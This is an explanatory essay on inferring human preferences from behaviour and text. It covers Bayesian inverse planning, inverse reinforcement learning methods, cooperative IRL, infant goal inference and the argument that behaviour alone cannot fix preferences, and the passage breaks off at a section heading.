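# Inferring human preferences from behaviour and text, with or without a shared body or community

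## What it means to infer what someone wants, and what a shared body or community could add

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, how they rate or compare options, or what they write and say. People do this for one another all day, mostly without noticing. Economists and psychologists have built formal models of it, and since at least 2000 computer scientists have tried to get machines to do it, because a system that acts for someone is of little use if it mistakes what they want. These machines have no human body, and nobody brought them up. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system can understand what people want, and part of the disagreement is about what "understand" and "want" mean.

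A colleague who is on a diet accepts a slice of cake at an office leaving party. She may have skipped lunch and been hungry. She may have thought it rude to refuse in front of the person who is leaving. Or she may have resolved that morning not to eat any cake, and given in when it was offered.

All three explanations fit what everyone in the room saw, and they imply different wants. If she was hungry, she wanted food, and a sandwich would have done as well. If she was being polite, she wanted to send a friend off warmly, and would have been relieved had the plate passed her by. If her will gave way, she wanted the cake and also wanted, more seriously, not to eat it. Someone who hopes to do well by her at the next party should bring sandwiches in the first case, hand her a glass to toast with in the second, and keep the cake at the far end of the room in the third. (Real motives mix, of course.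 She could be hungry and polite at once.)

### What there is to infer

Even with her motive settled, "what she wants" could mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes the targets an AI system might aim at on a person's behalf. Suppose the colleague tells the software assistant that orders her food "no cake this month". An assistant that took this instruction literally would strike the cake from the order for her daughter's birthday, but she intended only to stop eating cake herself. Gabriel thinks that to get from instructions to intentions, a system may even need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture, institutions and practices that let people grasp what a term implies.

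Her revealed preference is what her behaviour shows she prefers, which at the party was cake. Gabriel has several doubts about this target. People choose things that harm them, for example out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. People who have had little may adapt by lowering their expectations. And everyday choices reveal very little about what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies. One could ask instead what she would want if she were rational and informed, but that requires correcting the observed preferences, and observation alone doesn't show how to correct them.

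Interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Health is one, but most accounts of well-being also include social relationships, which give her a reason to eat the cake. Values, in Gabriel's usage, are what an individual or a society believes ought to be done. She may believe that one owes people a proper send-off, even on days when she would rather stay at her desk.

Companies that build AI systems already want their models to look beyond literal instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behaviour, a model should consider both the letter and the spirit of instructions and fill in details the user left out. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behaviour it intends them to have. Many inferences about what users want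 are mundane. A programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work and probably does not want it rewritten in another language, even if she mentions neither.

The research literature is often loose about these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The sample probably inflates the second figure, because the team collected papers that cite four well-known works, three of which are about training systems on human preferences or feedback. This selection doesn't explain the missing definitions as easily.

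"Preference" also has more than one meaning. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four. A person may enjoy one thing more than another, judge one better than another, favour one (as a hiring rule favours some applicants, whatever anyone feels about them), or simply choose one when offered both. These can conflict, as they do for the weak-willed colleague. She enjoys cake more than no cake and chose cake, but she judges no cake to be better, all things considered. Hausman argues that economists should, and mostly do, use "preference" to mean this overall judgement, and that it determines choice unless the person makes a mistake in acting on it. Giving in at the party seems to be such a mistake.

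Some economists would reject this exercise and define a person's preference as their pattern of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces this view to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and sets out two objections to it. Many choices depend on what the chooser believes will follow from them, so we cannot infer the chooser's ranking from the choice without knowing those beliefs. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning or losing a lottery. These objections seem right, at least where the aim is to help someone and not only to forecast demand. A preference, then, is a person's ranking of outcomes or options, whether or not they act on it or could put it into words.

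### What counts as understanding

Understanding what a colleague wants can mean predicting what she will choose. It can also mean explaining her choice by reasons she would accept as her own, at least on reflection. And people sometimes say that someone "really understands what I want" when he gives their wants weight in deciding what to do.

It is possible to predict what someone will choose without explaining why, and to do both without giving any weight to what they want. A bakery's sales software might predict from years of receipts that a customer will buy something sweet on Fridays, but contain nothing about why. A con artist needs to predict and explain a victim's choices accurately, but gives the victim's wants no weight. A doting uncle can give his niece's wants a great deal of weight and still buy her the wrong present.

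A model that predicts behaviour without explaining it can score well and still be wrong about what a person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict her smoking very well without capturing her wish to quit. If its output steers what she sees in a shop or a feed, she will be shown more cigarettes.

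Explanation also helps with cases that nobody has observed yet. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference only ranks one option above another, and that a modeller who does not know the reasons for the ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse. Suppose the next party has a bowl of crisps and no cake. The hungry colleague eats the crisps, but the polite one has no need to, since leaving them offends nobody. Understanding this difference requires the concept of rudeness, which both describes conduct and condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people build many of their preferences from them.

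### From evidence to an estimate

Planning runs from a goal to a plan, and *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the name "inverse planning" for the trip back, from an observed plan to the goal behind it. The trip takes three ingredients. There is the evidence, here a woman accepting cake. There is a model of how wants turn into behaviour: what a hungry person does when food appears, how often resolutions fail, what people do when they have mistaken beliefs. Whatever does the turning, biases and errors included, is the person's planner. And there are prior expectations about which wants are common in people like her and in situations like this. Put together, they yield an estimate, and in the usual formal treatment Bayes' rule does the combining:

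$$P(\text{want} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{want}) \times P(\text{want})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the party an observer gives a 20% chance that her motive is hunger, 50% that it is politeness and 30% that it is a temptation she is trying to resist. Suppose also that she would take an offered slice 90% of the time if hungry, 80% if polite and 60% if tempted. When she takes it, the observer's estimates barely change, to about 24%, 53% and 24%, because all three motives made the act likely. She then leaves half the slice on the plate. If hungry people do that 10% of the time, polite people 60% and tempted people 20%, the estimates become 6%, 82% and 12%, and the observer can be fairly confident that she was being polite.

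The conclusion in that second step depended mostly on the assumed percentages, which the half-eaten slice does not provide. Anyone who has been hungry knows that hungry people tend to finish their food, and people learn by going to such parties that polite guests often leave half. A human body and a place in a community are therefore possible sources of the model of behaviour and the prior expectations. The model and expectations would still be needed after more observation, because even an unlimited record of her behaviour would fit more than one combination of wants and planner.

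Experiments by Evans and colleagues show people using background information in this way. Participants saw a figure on a map set off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, pass a donut shop on the way, and end up in the donut shop. One group had already seen the figure go to the café twice, and knew that it had accurate information about what was where. They gave their highest ratings to the explanation that it had given in to temptation. Another group saw a similar scene without that history or assurance, and wrote explanations in their own words. Some still mentioned temptation, but these participants more often supposed that the figure did not know about a closer donut shop, or that it liked this one better. The comparison is imperfect because the groups did different tasks and the second map allowed the two donut shops to differ in quality. Still, the results fit the three-part picture,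 since people with different background information tended to infer different wants from much the same walk.

### What a body might supply

*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of having a body. "External embodiment" is sensing and acting in the world, and "internal embodiment" is tracking one's own internal states and keeping them within limits, as bodies do with temperature, water and blood sugar. A robot that carries plates round the party has external embodiment but doesn't get hungry. To infer what the colleague wants, a system could draw on external embodiment to understand that it is awkward to stand in a crowd holding a plate and not eat from it. Internal embodiment could help it understand how missing lunch affects a person by four in the afternoon.

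Having a similar body helps an observer quite a lot in inferring what someone wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, changes in blood sugar go together with changes in how people eat, and one plausible reading is that the bodily change alters what the person prefers, though people can often resist. An observer who has felt this knows something about how wants shift over an afternoon. Kadambi and colleagues go further and argue that people's models of their own bodies are critical to social reasoning, because people map the movements of others onto their own.

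Part of the paper's evidence is that AI models do badly with point-light displays, in which a few dots mark a human figure. One model described a slightly rotated display as a constellation. The failure is striking, but seeing a person in a pattern of dots is very different from knowing why she took the cake. The paper also reports marked improvement from one version of Google's Gemini to the next and predicts more, which would be odd if the missing body were the obstacle.

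Having a body is also different from having a human one. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a press account of the journal version of the same work, describes proposed internal states for AI that need not copy human biology and could be persistent signals that track uncertainty, processing load and confidence. A system with such signals would have an internal life of sorts, in the functional sense, but it is not obvious that monitoring its processing load would teach it anything about wanting sugar. If the argument for a body is that one reads others by analogy with oneself, then the body has to be similar to a human one.

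### What membership might supply

Belonging to a community also covers several relations. A person can be raised in it, learning its language, habits and standards (socialisation), she can take part in what it does, and she can be answerable to it, meaning that others may fairly blame her for breaking its rules and she has some reason to care. A person can have one of these relations without another. Someone who emigrated at eighteen was raised in a place but no longer takes part in its life, while someone who arrived at forty may take part fully. A tourist is answerable for jumping a queue even on her first day. An AI model that answers questions for an office all day arguably takes part in the office's work, but nobody raised it there, and it is unclear what it would mean for the staff to hold it to account.

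Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that no one can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples, also about cake, is a person who always takes the second-largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. When a large slice is added, she takes the medium one. Someone from a community where people are brought up not to take the biggest piece would see that she is following the same rule both times, while an observer who knew only her choices would think her preference between small and medium had reversed for no reason.

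A critic can reply that the options were described incompletely. "The medium slice when it is the largest on offer" and "the medium slice beside a larger one" are different options, and the inconsistency disappears once the observer lists them separately. This reply is fair and saves the formal theory, but the observer still has to know that being the largest on offer matters and being nearest the window does not, which the choices alone did not show. Members of the community already know this. An outsider might learn it by being told, or by reading enough about manners. On a stronger view, associated with Wittgenstein, the words in such an explanation get their meaning from shared activities and reactions, a "form of life", so an outsider who has only the words may not understand what they mean.

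### Three meanings of "required"

Claims that understanding people requires a body or a community can be much stronger or weaker than they look. They may mean that understanding is impossible without one, or that it is harder, taking more data or leaving more errors. They may also mean only that humans happen to rely on bodies and communities to understand each other, as some people use their fingers to add even though arithmetic does not require them.

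Showing that something is impossible without a body requires an argument that no other source could supply what the body supplies. Showing that it is harder requires comparing, on the same task, systems or people that have what the body supplies with those that lack it. Brain imaging of people watching other people mostly tells us how humans happen to do it. Kadambi and colleagues write that internal embodiment is "required" if AI models are to reach human-level generalisation and prosocial behaviour. Yet the findings they cite on social understanding come largely from brain imaging, which shows that some regions active when a person acts are also active when that person watches someone else act. They write more cautiously that this system "may support" the understanding of actions and intentions. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether a system could get the same understanding another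 way, for instance from the enormous amount that people have written about being hungry, being polite and giving in.

The answer could also depend on the kind of understanding in question, so an argument that settles it for one kind may not settle it for another. A system with no body might be able to predict that the colleague will take the cake, and explain why in words she would accept, but still need something more before it would give her wants any weight. Or outsiders might fail at prediction itself, because the relevant habits are too local for anyone to have written them down.

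## Inferring a goal from what people do

The percentages in the party example were made up. To calculate such numbers, an algorithm needs a precise description of the situation in which the person is choosing. Most of the research uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

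Golf fits this description, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot, and difficult shots have less predictable results. Every stroke costs one point, so a good player tries to take as few as possible. A full plan for playing, with an action for every state, is a policy. Its value is the total reward it brings on average, after discounting:

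$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $R(s_t)$ the reward for the state at step $t$. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest value under a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for the reward function given the behaviour. For example, someone who watched golfers for long enough without knowing the rules should be able to work out that each stroke counts against the player.

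### From behaviour to a reward function

An IRL algorithm takes the MDP without its reward function, a record of what someone did, and an assumption about how well people pursue their rewards. It returns a reward function or a probability distribution over reward functions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three. Two require knowing what the person would do in every state, and the third works from a limited number of recorded paths, which is more realistic.

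If the person acts optimally, then in every state her action must be worth at least as much in the long run as any alternative. Each comparison of this kind rules out some reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition as an inequality that must hold for every action $a$:

$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

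The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ give the probabilities of moving between states under her own policy and under action $a$, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state. So the inequality requires her own action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those $a$ leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because a person who is indifferent to everything has no reason to act differently. Many less trivial reward functions pass too. Ng and Russell suggested picking one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty that favours functions in which few states carry any reward. This rule of thumb gives a usable answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the person feels strongly or cares about only a few things.

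Much current learning from demonstrations copies what people do without inferring a reward function. Robotics groups train networks on recordings of people steering robot arms, and developers of language models train them on example answers that people wrote. This can work well where new situations resemble the recorded ones. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the usual argument for inferring rewards instead, which is that a system with a reward function can compute a new policy when the environment changes. If a commuter's usual bridge closes, a system that copies her turns has no example to follow, but one that has inferred her dislike of motorways can plan another route.

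### Learning to drive from two minutes of driving

Abbeel and Ng (2004) observe in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that drivers trade off many things, including speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive but could not confidently specify how much weight each of these should get. They wanted an algorithm to infer the weights from a demonstration.

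A designer lists the features that might matter, such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car". The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights, so the value of any way of driving depends only on these weights and on how much of each feature the driving produces over time. If the learner's driving produces nearly the same totals as the expert's, it must be nearly as good by the expert's standards, whatever the weights are.

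To match the totals, the algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats, until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny advantage.

In a simulated highway test, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and in the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as possible. The learned controllers' driving looked like his in all five styles. In the nice style, both he and the controller spent about 60% of the time in the right lane.

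In the fifth style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, so he crashed into the ones in front of him. The learned controller's reward weights were 0.81 for the middle lane and 0.009 for collisions. Taken literally, the positive weight on collisions means that he slightly liked crashing, although the crashes were only a side effect of where he liked to drive. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance and that the algorithm may never recover the true reward function. That is enough for steering a car through similar traffic, but the learned weights would be a poor basis for inferring what the driver wants.

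The list of features also came from people. The researchers already knew that lanes and collisions matter to drivers and that the colour of the car ahead mostly doesn't. They acknowledge that relying on a list is less restrictive when the list is rich enough, and that at the extreme every combination of state and action could have its own feature. But a longer list leaves more weights to estimate, and in their grid-world tests the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which features mattered.

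### Allowing for mistakes

People miss turnings and pick the wrong biscuit, and a method that assumes perfect choices can find itself with no sensible reward function left. Ramachandran and Amir assume instead that people choose better options more often. This is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

$Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on, if $R$ is the reward function. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. She chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always chooses the best action when $\beta$ is large.

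Suppose someone whom we have watched at many parties takes cake over fruit 73% of the time. Dividing the formula for cake by the formula for fruit cancels the denominators, leaving

$$\frac{0.73}{0.27} = e^{\beta (V_{\text{cake}} - V_{\text{fruit}})}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the gap in value between cake and fruit is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. The unit has no meaning outside the model. With $\beta = 2$, the same choices would imply half the gap, because the data determine the product of $\beta$ and the gap.

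The formula also determines how much an observer should learn from a single choice. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the value gap is 1 in favour of cake or 1 in favour of fruit. With $\beta = 1$, seeing her take cake once raises the probability that she prefers cake to 73%, and three times in a row raises it to about 95%. With $\beta = 5$, a single choice raises it to 99%. An observer who overestimates people's reliability will therefore become too confident too quickly about what they like.

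Ramachandran and Amir use Bayes' rule, as in the party example, to combine this likelihood with a prior over reward functions. The prior might favour reward functions in which most states have rewards near zero, or in which a few states are goals and the rest have slightly negative rewards. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, which is useful because quite different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. They tested the method on simulated agents that behaved somewhat suboptimally in randomly generated worlds with between 10 and 1,000 states. Its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's approach.

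Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential rule to whole paths and not to one action at a time. Like Abbeel and Ng, they look for behaviour that matches the demonstrator's feature totals, but many different mixtures of paths do that. They choose the mixture with the greatest entropy, which commits itself to nothing beyond the match. It turns out to have the form

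$$P(\text{path}) \propto e^{\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}}}$$

where $f_{\text{path}}$ counts the features along the path and $\theta$ holds the weights. The two versions can disagree. Imagine three equally good routes from home to work, two of which begin with the same left turn. When the rule applies to each turn, the driver goes left half the time, so each of those two routes gets 25% and the remaining route gets 50%. When it applies to whole routes, each gets a third. The second answer seems more reasonable, since the driver has no reason to favour a route merely because it splits off early.

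Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model used road type, speed, number of lanes and a count of turns. When it was given the start and end of trips not used in training, its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the route the driver took. A version with the turn-by-turn rule reached 77.3%. Predicting the fastest route, with no learned preferences, reached 72.4%.

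Wanting to arrive soon explains most of what the drivers did, and the learned preferences added about six percentage points. That improvement is useful for a navigation service, but it is harder to interpret as evidence of what taxi drivers want, because a route may reflect a passenger's instructions or the effect on the fare, and the model has no features for either.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that maximum-entropy methods have mostly replaced earlier methods that look for the widest margin. They object that treating errors as noise accounts for random slips but not for systematic and unknown biases, which raise a deeper problem.

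### What more observation can settle

Even if people made no mistakes, their behaviour would leave some ambiguities about their rewards. One is a matter of units. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes which policy is best, just as it makes no difference whether a shop keeps its accounts in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, and for predicting or helping one person it is. (Comparing how much two people want something is another matter, since each person's scale is arbitrary.)

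Reward shaping produces a less obvious one. Engineers sometimes speed up training by adding a bonus for progress, and a certain kind of bonus leaves the best policy untouched. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, say its closeness to the cake table, and pay an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long path the payments cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

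The reward left after the cancellation depends only on where the person started, so it cannot affect which way she should go. An observer therefore can't tell someone who only wants cake from someone who also enjoys each step towards it and dislikes each step back just as much. Watching her in a different room wouldn't help, because the same cancellation happens in every room. Amin and Singh avoid this ambiguity by assuming that rewards depend only on the state a person reaches, not on the move that took her there.

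Other goals can't be inferred from what a person did because they never affected it. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, a bit less, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same movements in the original maze, but moving the walls can show which is right. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, the observer learns that it values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

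An observer who could design environments freely would need surprisingly few of them to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find its favourite and least favourite. It then offers a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision wanted. In a simulated ten-by-ten maze with rewards of up to 10, the best result Amin and Singh could get from any single environment still misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

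They accept that nobody has this sort of control over an agent's surroundings, and it would be alarming if a company had it over its customers. Ordinary life still provides some useful variation, as when the colleague's next party has crisps and no cake. The method also relies on her choosing optimally, or at least on the observer knowing how her choices go wrong.

### When the person is teaching

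So far the person has behaved as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think this is the wrong model for a household robot and its owner. Someone who makes her morning coffee efficiently gives the robot a poor lesson. She would do better to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long, neither of which gets her coffee any sooner. (They also note that the robot should learn to get coffee for her, and not to want coffee.)

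"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a two-player game with a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot does well only if it learns her reward, so she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to pay attention to what she does. Nobody has to program teaching or learning as separate goals.

In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she slightly prefers staples, so that a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If only her own two items counted, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that reads her action as an ordinary choice, and that started with no idea of her taste, will take two staples as a sign of a fairly strong preference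 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later.

Her best demonstration is therefore not the action that earns her the most reward, and a designer who assumes that users do what they like best will misread the ones who are trying to be helpful. The same holds in a navigation task that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated. A demonstrator that pursued its own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A demonstrator that chose its path to be informative visited other good spots too. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the informative paths led to better robot behaviour. An algorithm played the human, so these results show what good teaching would achieve but not whether people teach that way.

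The theory also lets the players agree in advance on what each action will mean, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games, which let them relax the assumption that the human is rational and try larger problems. In their solutions the human still teaches and the robot still interprets her actions as teaching, so the two still need a shared understanding of what those actions mean. When a parent ties a shoelace slowly to show a child how, the child has to recognise that the slowness is part of the lesson, not part of how one ties shoes. People may well learn such conventions by growing up among other people, but a robot's designers could supply them or its users could explain them.

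*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that teaching doesn't remove the ambiguities that come from seeing behaviour in only one environment. A person can teach a robot a lot about what she wants in her kitchen and still leave it unsure what she wants in her garden.

### How adults and infants infer goals

Baker and colleagues propose that people do something very like Bayesian IRL when they watch one another, inferring goals from movements by assuming that others plan more or less rationally.

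They built this proposal into a computer model and compared its answers with people's judgements of simple animations, in which an agent moved through a maze containing a few objects it might be heading for. The model penalises each step in proportion to its length, so the modelled agent tends to take short paths, but it sometimes errs. One experiment asked people, while the agent was still moving, what its goal was. Another asked what its goal had been earlier, and a third asked where it would go next. The researchers also varied the kinds of goals the model allowed. A woman who suddenly turns and runs the other way may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand, but a model in which everyone has one fixed goal must treat her turn as an error.

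People's judgements gave quantitative support to the ideas that they assume others are approximately rational and that they can switch between different notions of a goal. Baker and colleagues say this support applies to the simplified setting of the mazes. Viewers could see the whole layout, and the model assumed that the agent could too, so false beliefs never came up. Nobody had to work out which objects could be goals, either. An observer of the colleague at the party has no list of possible goals, and has to think of politeness before he can assign it a probability.

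Infants show the beginnings of this ability. Baker and colleagues review experiments in which six-month-olds treated simple human movements as directed at goals, and others in which infants between six and twelve months old did the same for two-dimensional shapes moving on a screen. If the infants saw a shape take an efficient path to something, they expected it to take whichever path was most efficient after the obstacles changed. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, they could infer the third. Some psychologists think that infants do this by assuming only that actions reach goals efficiently, without attributing beliefs or desires to the shapes. According to Liu and Spelke (2017), children attribute beliefs and desires by the age of five and assume that people plan for the greatest utility, but where this capacity comes from remains an open question.

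Effort is evidence of how much someone values a goal, as well as of what the goal is. If a colleague climbs four flights of stairs for cake but won't cross the corridor for fruit, she evidently likes cake better, even if nobody ever offered her both. Liu, Ullman and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017 that ten-month-olds draw this kind of inference. The infants watched a cartoon figure that was willing to make more effort to reach one target than another. When it later chose the target it had been less willing to work for, they looked longer, which is usually taken as a sign of surprise.

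These infants watched shapes with no arms, legs or faces, and some of the shapes jumped over walls, which a ten-month-old cannot do. So an observer does not seem to need a body like the agent's, or the ability to perform the action herself, to infer a simple goal. But the infants did have bodies, and they may have used their experience of reaching and crawling to judge what counts as effort. This possibility is part of a wider dispute over whether people understand others by simulating them.

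## Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

An infant who expects a moving shape to take the shortest path is assuming something about how the shape acts. Algorithms that infer rewards rely on similar assumptions, for example that people choose better actions more often. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who makes no such assumption and has to infer from a person's behaviour both what the person wants and how well they go about getting it. They proved that no amount of behaviour would let the observer rule out anything the person might want.

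### Splitting behaviour into wants and a planner

The proof gives the observer every advantage. He knows how the person's surroundings work, and he knows her whole policy. He can already predict everything she does, so further watching would add nothing. His remaining task is to split the policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. Formally, a planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits the evidence if

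$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, take the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. For example, a colleague who accepts cake at an office party might want above all to live in Antarctica but have a planner that makes her accept cake regardless, and nothing she does could rule this out.

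Mathematicians call this kind of result a no-free-lunch theorem because it shows that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions. This result goes further than the ambiguities Amin and Singh studied. Changing the person's surroundings, as they did with the walls of their maze, doesn't help, because some planner will fit whatever she does next.

The choices between cake and fruit show the problem on a small scale. All of these explanations predict that she takes cake 73% of the time:

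| Value of cake minus value of fruit | Planner |
|---|---|
| +1 | noisily rational, $\beta = 1$ |
| +0.5 | noisily rational, $\beta = 2$ |
| −1 | tends to pick the worse option, $\beta = -1$ |
| 0 | takes cake 73% of the time, whatever it is worth to her |

Someone who only wants to forecast how much cake will be left over can ignore the differences, but they matter to someone who orders her lunch, because her planner is then no longer part of the process. He should order cake if the gap is positive and fruit if it is −1.

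Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt and colleagues, 2017) to show how badly a helper could do. Whatever the helper does, some reward function fits the evidence, and under that function his shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest shortfall possible under any reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

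The Antarctic explanation is silly, but an observer can't rule out all silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and find that some very silly explanations are also very simple by this measure.

In one explanation, the colleague wants nothing. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner is a script that lists what she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Each action she takes earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake. The last explanation reverses the signs, so she hates everything she does and her planner always picks the worst option.

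These silly explanations are short because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. Running a planner on a reward function produces a policy, so any pair of the two that fits her behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. The silly pairs are only a few lines longer than that program. An explanation such as "she likes cake, is trying to lose weight and gives in when she is tired" can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than they are.

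The signs can also be reversed in a sensible explanation. For any planner $p$, define a planner $-p$ that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals then cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A person who likes cake and is fairly sensible behaves exactly like a person who dislikes cake and is fairly perverse, and the second description is only a few characters longer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't either, because in each of the implausible pairs one of the two is trivially simple.

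Favouring simple theories works much better in ordinary prediction, because later observations tend to show when a simple theory is false. Someone who thinks all swans are white may eventually see a black one. But all the explanations of the colleague's behaviour will always make the same predictions, so no observation can correct an observer who starts with the wrong explanation.

### Theorem and conjecture

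The claim that any reward function fits any policy has been fully proved. The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. This seems a fair assumption.

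They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept as sensible is much longer than the silly ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably already solve the problem. One of their arguments is that human biases are full of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to describe all these details correctly.

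However, much of that detail is already in the policy, which records what she would pay after seeing any digits. The sensible explanation adds the verdict that the digits should not have mattered, which might not take long to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such verdicts vary widely. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who adopts one set of verdicts therefore has to specify which. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the length of the specification is hard to estimate.

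An observer who looks for the simplest explanation has no reason to choose the sensible one, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, he will prefer an absurd explanation, and if it is false, the absurd and sensible explanations are about equally simple.

Evidence from inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and calling his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he must have a better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, but for different reasons. Someone who could inspect the steps that led to her call might be able to tell what she wanted, but he would need some way of telling what her brain states stand for, including which ones represent her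 chance of winning.

### Building biases into the model

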